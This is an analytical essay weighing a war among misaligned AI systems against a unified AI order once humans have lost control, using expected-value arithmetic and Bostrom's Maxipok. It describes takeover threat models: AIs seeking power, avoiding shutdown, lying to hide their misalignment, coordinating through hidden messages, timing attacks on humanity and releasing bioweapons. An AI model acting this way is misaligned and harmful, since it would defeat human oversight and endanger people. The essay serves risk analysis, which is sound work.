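# Should humanity prefer war among AI systems to a stable unified AI order?

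## The choice and its four possible outcomes

Most writing on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how people might lose control of very capable AI systems and how to prevent it. A smaller body of work covers what would happen if prevention failed. Suppose AI systems with their own aims run the laboratories, factories and weapons, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. The systems may then fight one another for control, or they may unite, either because one defeats the rest or because several reach a lasting agreement.

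A war among AI systems might kill everyone as a side effect. It might also exhaust the combatants, or lead one side to look for human allies, and so give people a way to regain influence. Under a unified AI order, the planet is less likely to become a battlefield, but people may live on indefinitely without ever running their own affairs again. Both options are gambles, and the choice between them depends on how probable each outcome is and how good or bad it would be.

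### The terms of the comparison

A misaligned AI is one whose aims conflict with what people want for themselves. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a system that trades shares. If it tries to make money for its owner but misjudges a stock, it has failed through poor judgment, not misaligned aims. Misalignment alone doesn't threaten the species. Carlsmith imagines a misaligned grid controller that, in certain storms, sends electricity to one town and neglects another. He worries about misaligned systems that also seek power, which many would have reason to do, since power helps with almost any aim.

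The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future unipolar if a single superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) shapes it, and multipolar if several do. The entry *Multipolar Scenarios* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, defines multipolar more loosely, as a future in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Under either definition, a multipolar world may be peaceful, since several AI powers could trade and keep treaties for centuries. A conflict world is the narrower case in which several powerful AI systems fight one another for control. A multipolar world also does not necessarily have a place for people. Carlsmith points out that no single human or institution rules the earth, yet chimpanzees have no say in how it is run.

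The idea of a unified order goes back to the "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain. It need not be one mind or office. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that enforces itself because its followers favour one another. A unified AI order is a singleton in which one AI system, or several acting under a binding agreement, holds lasting, decisive power. A truce that any party could break at will would not qualify.

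### Extinction and existential catastrophe

People could lose control to AI systems without dying out. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that catastrophe is not guaranteed even if an AI system is misaligned and vastly stronger than humanity, and examines when people might escape it, with and without rivals to the strongest AI system. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, puts the chance of literal extinction after a takeover by misaligned AI at around 25%, and the expected death toll at about half of all living people. The AI systems might spare people mainly because doing so would probably delay their industrial expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even faint concern for people might therefore be enough for them to do so. These rough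 guesses, which the notes describe as low-effort, rest on speculation about what such systems would care about.

People could survive and still lose most of what the future might have held. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that could bring Earth-originating intelligent life to an early end or permanently ruin most of its chances of a good future. Extinction is only one of four kinds of existential catastrophe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later destroys them. Permanent rule by misaligned AIs fits flawed realisation best, because the technology would mature but people would have no say in its use.

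Carlsmith is 95% confident that permanent and unintended disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. The main doubt he considers is that AI systems might create a valuable future without people in charge. Bostrom's wording raises a similar difficulty, since AI systems that replaced people might count as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Below, "extinction" means that people die out, whatever the AI systems do afterwards.

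People under a unified AI order would be unable to tell, for a long time, whether their subjection was permanent or a bad century before a recovery. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes a similar point about an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks certain to last, observing that nobody living soon afterwards could know that it would.

### Four endings and two gambles

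A small numerical example makes the comparison definite. It has four possible endings, each with an invented value.

Recovery, worth 100, means that people regain real influence over their future, even if the AI systems remain. Carlsmith mentions compromises in which people share power with misaligned systems, but he doubts they would last, because systems with long-term goals would keep trying to enlarge their share. Such a compromise would count as recovery only while people kept their real influence.

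Bleak survival, worth 5, means people live on but permanently lack power over their future. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, includes a mild version in which a misaligned AI keeps humans as "pets", limiting their growth without causing immense suffering.

Extinction is worth 0 by convention. This matches how Greaves measures the value of humanity's future, as the amount that would be lost if humanity went immediately but painlessly extinct. Philosophers dispute how large that amount is and whether it is even positive. Greaves notes that the answer depends on whether it is a loss when happy people never come to exist, how heavily suffering weighs against happiness, and what humans do to other animals.

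An outcome worse than extinction is a future with so much suffering that no future at all would be better. It is worth −100. The victims need not be human. In one example from the LessWrong entry, a misaligned AI wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations.

| Outcome | Value | Unified AI order | Conflict world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| Bleak survival | 5 | 89% | 30% |
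| Extinction | 0 | 9.9% | 59% |
| Worse than extinction | −100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Expected value** | | **5.35** | **10.5** |
| **Standard deviation** | | **about 10** | **about 32** |

These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has the data to derive better ones. But there is some reasoning behind the direction of the differences. Recovery is rarer under a unified order, or singleton, because, as Bostrom argues, the usual remedies for bad government stop working there. A failing state may lose ground to competitors, be invaded, lose people to emigration or face reformers inspired by a better neighbour, but a singleton has no neighbours. It might also use surveillance to stay stable for ever. Extinction is rarer because a singleton can stop arms races. Redwood Research adds that AI systems in an industrial race might decide that sparing people would slow them down too much, and that with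 many rogue systems at large, it is more likely that one of them would gain from mass death, for instance through a pandemic.

The percentages describe the final outcome, however long it takes to reach. Wars usually end, and the winner of a war among AI systems might set up its own unified order. If people then lived on without power, the result would count as bleak survival in the conflict column.

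The four endings are also coarse. Bleak survival, at 5, covers both a takeover that killed almost nobody and one that killed most people. How much this matters depends on which death tolls are likely. The Redwood notes give real weight to large death tolls short of extinction. *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on LessWrong, predicts either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because humans would fight back. If Levin is right, little is lost by treating all bleak survival as one outcome.

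The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

- Unified AI order: (0.01 × 100) + (0.89 × 5) + (0.099 × 0) + (0.001 × −100) = 1 + 4.45 + 0 − 0.1 = 5.35
- Conflict world: (0.10 × 100) + (0.30 × 5) + (0.59 × 0) + (0.01 × −100) = 10 + 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 10.5

On these figures, conflict is nearly twice as good on average as the unified order, even though it has a 60% chance of ending in extinction or worse, compared with 10%. Almost all of conflict's value comes from its 10% chance of recovery.

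### Why variance doesn't settle it

The standard deviation measures how widely the outcomes spread around the expected value. It is the square root of the variance, which is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' squared distances from the expected value. The variance is about 104 for the unified order and 997 for conflict, so the standard deviations are about 10 and 32.

Variance includes both good and bad surprises, so calling conflict the high-variance option doesn't show that people with little to lose should prefer it. Suppose the conflict world's chances of recovery and of the worst outcome were swapped, giving recovery a 1% chance and the worst outcome a 10% chance. The standard deviation would rise only slightly, from about 31.6 to 32.4, but the expected value would fall from 10.5 to −7.5, and hardly anyone would take the gamble.

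Going from the unified order to conflict raises the probability of recovery by 9 percentage points, which adds 9 to the expected value. It lowers the probability of bleak survival by 59 points, which subtracts 2.95, and raises that of the worst outcome by 0.9 points, which subtracts another 0.9. Extinction becomes 49.1 points more likely, but this doesn't lower the total further because extinction is valued at zero and the lost survival is already counted. The expected value of conflict is therefore 5.15 higher than that of the unified order.

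### What could reverse the ranking

The value assigned to bleak survival is the most obvious weak point. With everything else fixed, the unified order is the better choice if bleak survival is worth more than about 13.7, which is still far below the 100 assigned to recovery. Someone could reach such a figure by placing considerable value on safe and comfortable lives even without power, or by counting whatever good the AI systems themselves bring about. The case for conflict is stronger for someone who thinks permanent subjection is worth less than 5.

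Lowering the value of the worst outcome, by contrast, favors the unified order, because that outcome is ten times as likely under conflict. The two gambles are equally good when the worst outcome is valued at about −670, and below that the unified order is better. A value of −670 is not extreme for anyone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness, even though the best outcome is valued at only 100.

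The probabilities matter just as much. If the chance of recovery in a conflict world is below 4.85%, with the difference going to extinction, the unified order has the higher expected value. Smaller changes can also reverse the result together. Conflict stays ahead if the worth of bleak survival doubles to 10, or if the chance of recovery in a conflict world falls from 10% to 7%, but with both changes the unified order leads by 9.8 to 9. So people can disagree about the conclusion without disagreeing greatly about any single input.

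Attitude to risk can reverse the ranking even if the probabilities and values stay the same. Expected value treats a 10% chance of 100 as being as good as a certain 10, but a careful person may reject that trade when the survival of the species is at stake. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows extra weight on the worse outcomes, which favours the unified order here. Bostrom's Maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, favours conflict because under it, bleak survival counts for nothing.

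This comparison assumes that people have lost control, and keeping control would be far better than either gamble. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that their models leave out two ways of avoiding the choice: people could resolve never to build strategic, power-seeking AI systems of this kind, or could find reliable ways to detect and disable them. Suppose, in the example, that keeping control is worth 100, the same as recovery, and that the chance of losing it is 10%. Replacing a unified order with a conflict world whenever control is lost would then add about 0.5 to the expected value of the future. Lowering the chance of losing control from 10% to 9% would add about 0.95. The gain of 0.5 also assumes that somebody could steer the AI systems towards war.

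## Thought experiments and scenarios about which world is safer

In the example, people recover ten times as often when AI systems fight as when they unite. Those percentages are invented. The few writers who have compared the two worlds directly also have no data, and argue from thought experiments and stories about the near future.

### One friendly system in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour a world with many AI systems, mainly because it improves the odds that some of them will be on people's side. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned with people. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population survives instead, the law of large numbers makes its aligned share likely to be close to 10%, so people would almost certainly have some advocates. They add that even if most systems are misaligned,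 people might have influence as part of a coalition, as small states sometimes do in international alliances.

The population has to be large to make it likely that at least one system is aligned. If each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of ten systems is. With fifty, the chance drops to about half a percent.

But even in a very large population, only about 10% of the systems would be aligned, and whether that helps people depends on how large an aligned minority they need. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein refer to a "critical mass" but don't give a number. If 5% is enough, a large population is almost sure to be safe. If people need 20%, it is almost sure to be unsafe, and a single winner with a 10% chance of being aligned is safer. So the thought experiment favours many systems only for someone who already believes that 10% is enough.

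The arithmetic also assumes that each system's aims are independent of the others', which is doubtful. AI companies use similar training methods on overlapping collections of text, and one company may run many copies of a single model. If a flaw in a shared method gives one system bad aims, the others probably have them too. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every system is aligned and a 90% chance that none is. Having many systems is then exactly as safe as having a single winner, before counting the risk of war.

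Most realistic cases lie somewhere between. If each of N systems has a probability p of being aligned, and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the aligned share is

p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

Adding systems shrinks the second term in the brackets but does not change ρ. With p at 10%, a hundred independent systems have an expected aligned share of 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about 10 points, and adding more systems cannot bring it below 9.5. Aligned shares near zero and near 20% are then both quite likely, so correlation would help people if a tenth were too few to protect them.

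*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation that prefers many systems, gives some reason to expect their aims to be correlated. Wu suggests that selection may keep reinforcing the goal of not being switched off, so that separate projects end up with AI systems of similar abilities and behaviour. Wu takes this similarity as a sign that the systems would reach a stalemate, but it is also a problem for anyone who counts on a tenth of them turning out differently from the rest.

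A friendly minority would also have to last. An AI system that spends part of its income on people has less to invest in its own growth. Suppose the friendly tenth grows by 9.5% a year and the others by 10%. After a century the friendly share has fallen from 10% to 6.6%, and after five centuries to about 1%. Weaker systems might slow this by combining against whichever one was growing fastest, but they would do so to protect themselves, and any protection for people would be incidental. A world of many systems allows for second chances, since people can learn from one bad system before building the next, and the other systems can contain it as a society contains its criminals. But that works best if defence is not much harder than attack and most of the other systems are aligned, and in this scenario nine in ten are misaligned.

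Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own reservation is about persistent war. Several AI systems might fight for a long time without any of them winning, and bystanders could die even if many of the systems were aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars are likely enough, people might be safer taking a single chance on one winner. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose people have a 10% chance of surviving under a single winner, a 30% chance in a multipolar world without persistent war, and no chance in one with it. The multipolar world is then safer only if the chance of persistent war is below two-thirds. They still tentatively judge it prudent to prefer many systems.

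That is a preference for a multipolar world, and it is strongest where the systems are mostly at peace. It gives much less support to a conflict world, which is the case they make an exception for. The gambles in the example also begin after people have lost control to misaligned systems, so the single winner no longer has a 10% chance of being aligned. Conflict could still be preferable if some of the combatants are friendly, or if people can make themselves useful to one that isn't.

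### Playing hostile systems off against each other

In Wu's worst case, none of the AI systems are friendly. They rule the earth, enslave people while they are still useful, then neglect them, and eliminate any who get in the way. Wu expects a single AI ruler to do much the same but thinks people would be far less likely to die out under several rulers. If one system tried to exterminate them, another might interfere, perhaps only because it thought their extinction would help its rival more than itself. Systems that were busy with each other might also give people time to recover some strength in secret. Wu cites the Chinese proverb about a snipe and a clam that fight until a fisherman catches them both.

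Wu also prefers competition in the dissertation's other two cases. If all the systems are benevolent, several are better than one because the others can stop a system that makes a mistake, such as drugging everyone to keep them happy. If some systems serve people and others don't, people can join the side that does. Wu admits that this could end badly, but would rather people fought for their future than watched an AI system decide it.

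This one-sided result depends heavily on how Wu defines competition. The systems have different goals, each holds only part of the world's power, none can destroy or control another, and the arrangement is stable for a significant time. These assumptions rule out a decisive war. Wu also leaves out most of the ways many systems could be worse than one: a war that kills people as a side effect, an alliance of AI systems against people, or an outcome worse than extinction.

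Some of the remaining reasons also don't clearly favour rivalry. In Wu's benevolent case, people and AI systems agree on rules in advance, and the systems punish any system that breaks them. If that agreement bound everyone permanently, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so the safety would come from unity. The fisherman in the proverb is stronger than either animal, but people would be the weakest party in a war among AI systems.

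Ruthenis argues the opposite in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most kinds of mental work). Ruthenis describes a pre-industrial tribe visited by two industrial nations that hate each other. The tribe offers to guide one nation to the resources it wants and help trap the other, in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two nations meet each other many times between the tribe's meetings with its chosen partner. The partner hints at the tribe's offer to win a point in another dispute. Its rival grows suspicious, works out the plan and makes a better offer, and the two nations divide the territory.

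The two nations don't need to be loyal to each other for this to happen. They can bargain faster with each other than with the tribe, which gives them more chances to shape the final deal in their own interests. AI systems could have the same advantage over people on a much larger scale. Ruthenis also describes more exotic possibilities. Superintelligences that reason alike might predict one another well enough to cooperate without communicating, or they might hide messages in ordinary text. They might also build a joint successor with a weighted mix of their aims and hand it all their resources. People couldn't join such a deal because they couldn't verify the successor's aims. Ruthenis finds these ideas plausible but thinks the argument works without them.

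Critch and Krueger (2020) describe similar handicaps in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research directions. People may have no stable place in a society of AI systems because they think too slowly, make worse decisions, and can't open their minds to inspection as a computer can. The last handicap could matter most in wartime, when allies need to know that a promise will be kept.

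Readers objected to the history in Ruthenis's essay. One pointed out that the colonial powers fought each other constantly, that tribes took different sides, and that their choices seem to have mattered, since the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot. Ruthenis replied by asking how often the colonised ended up better off as a result. Both may be right, because choosing the right ally could help a people survive without giving it back control of its land. In the terms of the example, this history is much better evidence that conflict raises the chance of bleak survival than that it raises the chance of recovery.

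The same reader thought that partly aligned systems would form a coalition around human interests and misaligned ones would form another against it, roughly as the Allies and the Axis did in the Second World War. That may be so, but the argument again depends on a friendly minority whose size is in doubt. Another reader described software that handles one request at a time and keeps no memory of the last. This design would give AI systems little opportunity to conspire, but people can insist on it only while they are still in charge.

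Ruthenis's story is too optimistic about people's position in one respect. The tribe can sell its knowledge of the land, but once AI systems run the mines and factories, people may have no such knowledge and little labour worth buying. A combatant would then protect them only if they could do something for it that its own machines couldn't.

This doesn't prove that hostile AI systems would ally, because fast negotiation helps them find a deal, but they still need a way to make each other keep it. Even so, if the risk of an alliance only halves the conflict world's chance of recovery, conflict loses almost all of its advantage in the example.

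### Early wars and late wars

Timing also matters. If an AI war breaks out while people still run the power stations, they have options that they would not have later. A simple model of a battle royale among AI systems shows when a system might strike early and when it might wait.

In this model, each system seeks control of the whole world to pursue its own goal, and knows that the others do too. Waiting makes a system stronger but gives new rivals time to appear. Let P be a system's chance of overcoming humanity if it attacks now, and N the number of comparable systems, including itself. If each is equally likely to win the war among them that follows, the system's overall chance of success is P/N.

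Suppose P starts at 1% and doubles every year, while N starts at one and grows by half every year. The chance of success rises for six or seven years, to about 7%, and starts to fall once P reaches 100%. This system should wait until it is sure to defeat people, then attack, and fight the other AI systems afterwards. If P instead grows by half each year and N doubles, the chance of success is 1% at the start, 0.75% after a year and lower every year after that. This system should attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail. An old version of a program has a similar reason to hurry if its makers are about to replace it with one that has slightly different aims.

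In one scenario, weak AI systems attack first. Their failed attacks would do some damage but also warn people what was coming, and might lead to better security or a halt to development. Other AI systems might even help people stop whichever rival was closest to winning, because they would lose if it won.

The strong, patient systems are much more dangerous. They attack people only when they are sure of success, and they fight each other only afterward, when no people are left to benefit. A pact between such systems would have the same result, even if each planned to betray the others once people were gone. In this model, then, rivalry helps people mostly before they lose control. The model is therefore weak support for the conflict world in the example, where people have already lost control.

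The model also exaggerates the pressure to fight, because it assumes that no two goals can both be served. An AI system that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue ones could agree to divide production according to their strength, such as 70% red and 30% blue. They would still have to trust each other to keep the bargain, a problem that economists and scholars of war have studied closely.

A war among AI systems could kill people without being aimed at them. Critch and Krueger argue that humans could not survive most possible future states of the earth, because they need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air and food. AI systems that can run without those things have no need to preserve them while they fight. Critch and Krueger treat warring systems as a single dangerous system when their combined behaviour threatens humanity, even if different teams built them. They suggest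 "peacekeeping" AI systems that detect violence and enforce an end to it, and early warnings that let developers recall their products. Developers can recall products only if people are still in charge. Peacekeepers strong enough to stop any war would hold decisive power, which would turn the world of conflict into a unified order.

### When the rivals make peace

*AI 2027*, a detailed forecast written as a story, has two endings, and in one of them the rival AI systems make peace. The story's leading American company, OpenBrain, discovers that its AI has been lying about research that might expose its misalignment. China is only a few months behind, and the people deciding whether to slow down would lose a lot of power if they did. In the "race" ending, they decide not to slow down.

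By 2029 the United States and China are both armed with weapons their AI systems designed. The two countries' superintelligences strike a bargain, disguised as a peace treaty that the governments negotiate with AI help. The superintelligences replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted aims of both. The robot economy grows rapidly, and people become less necessary to it. In 2030 it runs out of room and starts to encroach on the areas where people live. Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone, and the robots go on to settle the solar system.

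In this scenario, a unified AI order ends in extinction, or very close to it, although the two AI systems never go to war. The treaty keeps people from being caught between two armies, but it also means that neither system will ever need them as allies. The scenario is hard to reconcile with Redwood Research's estimate that sparing people would probably delay the AI systems by less than a month. For both to be right, Consensus-1 would have to care so little about people that it wouldn't accept even that short a delay to spare them.

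AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later story with many of the same characters, ends differently. It gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. It also has a Consensus-1, which rules the earth. According to the discussion on LessWrong, Consensus-1 would limit one AI system, Agent-4, to 25% of the resources in space and another, Deep-2, to 50%. The rest would go through human channels, such as companies that buy the right to mine asteroids. Robot police would enforce the division.

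A quarter of the resources in space would make people extremely rich. It is less clear that this would count as recovery, because they would own their share only as long as Consensus-1 chose to defend it, and they could not replace Consensus-1. Still, many people would value such a life at far more than 5 on the example's scale, and those who value it above the break-even point of about 13.7 should prefer the unified order. In both stories, a joint successor enforces a bargain between rivals, but one leads to mass death and the other to permanent wealth. The terms that AI systems would settle on for people therefore matter at least as much as whether the systems would make peace.

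Critch and Krueger also mention peace of this kind, though much more briefly than war. They write that an unexpected coalition of AI systems could lead to a "runaway loss of power for humanity". They don't say the coalition would be hostile, and it need not be. Systems that trade and negotiate mainly with one another could leave people without influence, even if none of them intended harm. Their survey doesn't conclude that one system is safer than several. They would advise building only one powerful AI system, or none, if the relations between several prove too complex to manage, but if those relations are manageable, the systems might keep each other in check.

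### From possible mechanisms to probabilities

A good scenario can show that an outcome is possible and identify the steps that would lead to it. *AI 2027* shows how a peace treaty could be fatal, and Ruthenis's tribe scenario shows how a clever offer could fail. Knowing these steps helps people see what to look for. For example, someone who wants to know whether AI systems would ally against people can study how well the systems verify each other's promises, or how similar their aims are.

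It is hard to get a probability from a story. Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely, since every detail has to come true. If each of five steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. A general outcome such as extinction may still be more likely than any one story about it, because many other routes lead to it. To estimate its probability, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the routes, including those nobody has thought of.

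*AI 2027* aims at predictive accuracy but is presented as one of many possible futures. The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* reports that the lead author's median date for an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Critch and Krueger say that they don't mean to predict the catastrophes they describe.

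Counting the dangers on each side doesn't help much. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that argues for taking decentralised futures more seriously, lists four risks of a multipolar world and seven of a unipolar one. It concedes that they are hard to weigh against each other, but suggests that the multipolar world might well be the lesser evil. The counts depend on how the risks are grouped, and one risk may matter more than all the others together. Several of the seven also concern human institutions. One is the corruption that comes with the struggle for the top job, but a lasting order run by misaligned AI systems might have no such struggle.

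The example shows which parts of the stories would matter most if someone could attach probabilities to them. If *AI 2027* persuades a reader to count half of the unified order's bleak survival as extinction, 44.5 percentage points move from survival to extinction, but the order's expected value falls only from 5.35 to about 3.1, because bleak survival was given so little value. Ruthenis's argument, by contrast, can remove almost all of conflict's lead by moving five points from recovery to extinction. On these values, whether people could regain real influence during or after an AI war matters far more than how many would survive under a stable AI government. Someone who places a high value on survival without power would conclude the opposite.

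## Moral theory: the rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Calculating an expected value requires putting a number on life without power, and people who agree about everything else may disagree about that number. Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, the best choice is whichever makes an acceptable outcome most likely, so we only have to judge whether each outcome is acceptable. This removes the need for a number, but the choice between a unified AI order and a conflict world still depends almost entirely on whether life without power is acceptable.

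### Why Bostrom proposed the rule

Bostrom set out the reasoning behind Maxipok in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper on what is lost by delaying technological progress. A civilisation that spread through space could support vast numbers of good lives, so every year of delay wastes some of them. If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as a rise of one percentage point in the chance of losing all of it. People are unlikely to cause a delay that long, but they may well change the risk by a percentage point. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) quotes Bostrom's conclusion that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He meant this for utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and judge gambles by their expected value.

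*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* advises anyone who wants to do good impartially to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls this a rule of thumb at best, since morality has other aims besides preventing catastrophe. He recommends it for setting priorities because people have limited altruism and could easily direct it to projects that do much less good.

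He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin doesn't favour either gamble here, because both carry some chance of the outcome worse than extinction.

A yes-or-no test loses little if the acceptable outcomes are all about equally good and the unacceptable ones about equally bad. Bostrom himself writes, in a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful when they vary continuously.

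### One outcome decides the verdict

With the example's probabilities fixed, the better option under this rule depends on whether bleak survival counts as acceptable. If it counts as an existential catastrophe, recovery is the only acceptable ending, and conflict is better because it has a 10% chance of an acceptable ending, compared with 1% under the unified order. If bleak survival counts as acceptable, the unified order is better, with a 90% chance compared with 40% under conflict.

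Both versions of the rule ignore large differences in value. The strict version, on which only recovery is acceptable, treats bleak survival, extinction and the outcome worse than extinction as equally bad. It would still favour conflict if the 59% chance of extinction in the conflict world became a 59% chance of the worst outcome, although the expected value would fall from 10.5 to −48.5. The lenient version treats recovery and bleak survival as equally good. It would rank certain bleak survival, worth 5, above a 99% chance of recovery with a 1% chance of extinction, which has an expected value of 99.

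MacAskill and Assadi lean towards the strict version. They imagine a misaligned superintelligence that takes power from people but conserves the species, as people conserve giant pandas. They call this an existential catastrophe, but they also stipulate that the resulting future has almost no value. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, likewise describes an existential catastrophe as something that leaves the future roughly as bad as extinction would. On this definition, losing power is an existential catastrophe only if the future that follows is nearly worthless. Bleak survival at 5 out of 100 probably qualifies, but a much better life under AI rule would not.

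Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) uses the word "shrieks" for futures that reach advanced technology but realise only a small part of what was possible and desirable. His examples include a superintelligence that pursues faulty goals and a stable, intolerant world government. He concedes that nobody can say which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. He considers, without settling, the view that much of what is desirable is for people now alive to survive and share in the better future. On that view, even a smooth transition would be a catastrophe if it came after almost all of them had died.

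If whether an outcome is acceptable depends on how people now living fare, a unified AI order that kept most of them healthy for centuries would do well, even if they never governed themselves. A war would do badly if it killed most of them, even if their descendants later regained control.

Someone unsure whether bleak survival is acceptable could assign a probability q that it is. The chance of an acceptable outcome is then 1% + 89% × q under the unified order and 10% + 30% × q under conflict. The two are equal when q is about 15%. Carlsmith's 95% confidence that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe leaves a q of at most 5%. At 5%, the chance is 11.5% under conflict and 5.45% under the unified order. With four times as much doubt, a q of 20%, the rule favours the unified order. The 15% threshold is close to the break-even value of 13.7 for bleak survival, because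 a 15% chance of being fully acceptable works much like a value of 15 out of 100. They differ slightly because Maxipok treats the outcome worse than extinction as no worse than extinction itself.

The strict version also depends heavily on the least certain number in the table, the 10% chance of recovery in a conflict world. If the true chance were 1%, the gambles would rank equally under the strict version. The 10% estimate may be too high because of what Bostrom calls "good-story bias". Films and novels rarely end with humanity suddenly dying out, but they often show heroes driving off monsters or robot armies, so people may overestimate how likely such victories are. They may overestimate the chance of regaining their freedom while their AI rulers fight for the same reason.

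### The chance of catastrophe and the quality of what remains

MacAskill and Assadi object to Maxipok even where the classification is clear. They argue that an action can do great good or harm by changing how good the future is if no existential catastrophe occurs, even if the action doesn't change the chance of one.

They compare each action with a baseline in which the time or money is wasted. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the action is taken, and K the expected value of the future if catastrophe is avoided. P₀ and K₀ are the same quantities for the baseline. If catastrophe is worth zero, the action changes expected value by

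(P − P₀) × K₀ + P × (K − K₀).

The first term, the action's "existential impact", comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, its "trajectory impact", comes from making the future better or worse if catastrophe is avoided.

In their main example, advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on earth, and there is a 1% risk that this happens during the century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If survival without the government is worth 1, refusing it has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and accepting it has an expected value of 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. In terms of the formula, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the government makes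 the future worse by 0.04. Maxipok still favours it, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as a catastrophe.

The example covers only one century's risk. If the same 1% risk returned every century and only a world government could remove it, humanity would have about a 94% chance of surviving six centuries without one. The government would then be slightly better, as long as most of the future's value lay beyond those six centuries. So the verdict depends on whether the danger lasts as long as the loss of freedom.

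A unified AI order is a much more extreme version of the same trade. It lowers the chance of extinction or worse from 60% to 10%, but most of the futures it saves are worth only 5. If the unified order is the baseline and conflict is the action, the formula divides the difference between them as follows:

| Part of conflict's advantage | Bleak survival is a catastrophe | Bleak survival is acceptable |
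|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | +9.00 | −3.03 |
| Trajectory impact | 0 | +9.08 |
| Differences among catastrophes | −3.85 | −0.90 |
| **Total** | **+5.15** | **+5.15** |

In the first column, only recovery avoids catastrophe. Conflict raises the probability of recovery by nine points, but it has no trajectory impact because recovery is worth 100 in either world. In the second column, conflict lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 40%, but the average value of the futures that avoid it rises from about 6.1 to 28.75 because a much larger share of them are recoveries.

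The third row isn't part of the formula, which values every catastrophe at zero, but the example needs it because some of its catastrophes aren't worth zero. With that row included, the total is the same under either classification, so the classification matters only to someone who considers existential impact alone, which is what following Maxipok amounts to.

The second column is also a counterexample to the more precise version of Maxipok that MacAskill and Assadi define in order to argue against. On this version, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action with close to the greatest overall impact also has close to the greatest existential impact. An action that achieves 90% of the possible overall impact might, for instance, have to achieve at least 88% of the possible existential impact. On the example's numbers, if bleak survival is acceptable, conflict has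 the greater overall impact but a negative existential impact.

### Near-worthless or near-best

Maxipok would be safe to follow if futures came in only two kinds, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Under this assumption, possible futures cluster at two levels of value, one near zero and one very high, and no action can move the future outside these clusters. If differences within each cluster are also small, the only useful thing people can do is make the good cluster more likely.

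One argument for Dichotomy is that any civilisation that becomes good enough will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. Bostrom has mentioned this idea, and MacAskill and Assadi compare it to a planet's gravity, which captures an object once it comes close enough. They object that an immortal dictator, possibly an AI, could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it so as not to have a change of heart. This objection is particularly strong for a unified order run by misaligned AI systems. But life under that order could still have some worth. As MacAskill and Assadi say of dictators in general, the society's value could fall anywhere from terrible to excellent, depending on what the ruler wants.

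Another argument is that the best use of resources may be far better than the others. Suppose some arrangement of matter, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", produces a thousand times as much value per unit of resources as most of the likely alternatives. A future in which nobody aims to produce it would then be worth almost nothing by comparison.

There is little evidence on whether the best experiences can be far better than merely good ones. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next, which suggests that they can be. But MacAskill and Assadi, who remain agnostic, doubt that many people would give up ten years as good as their best moments for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience.

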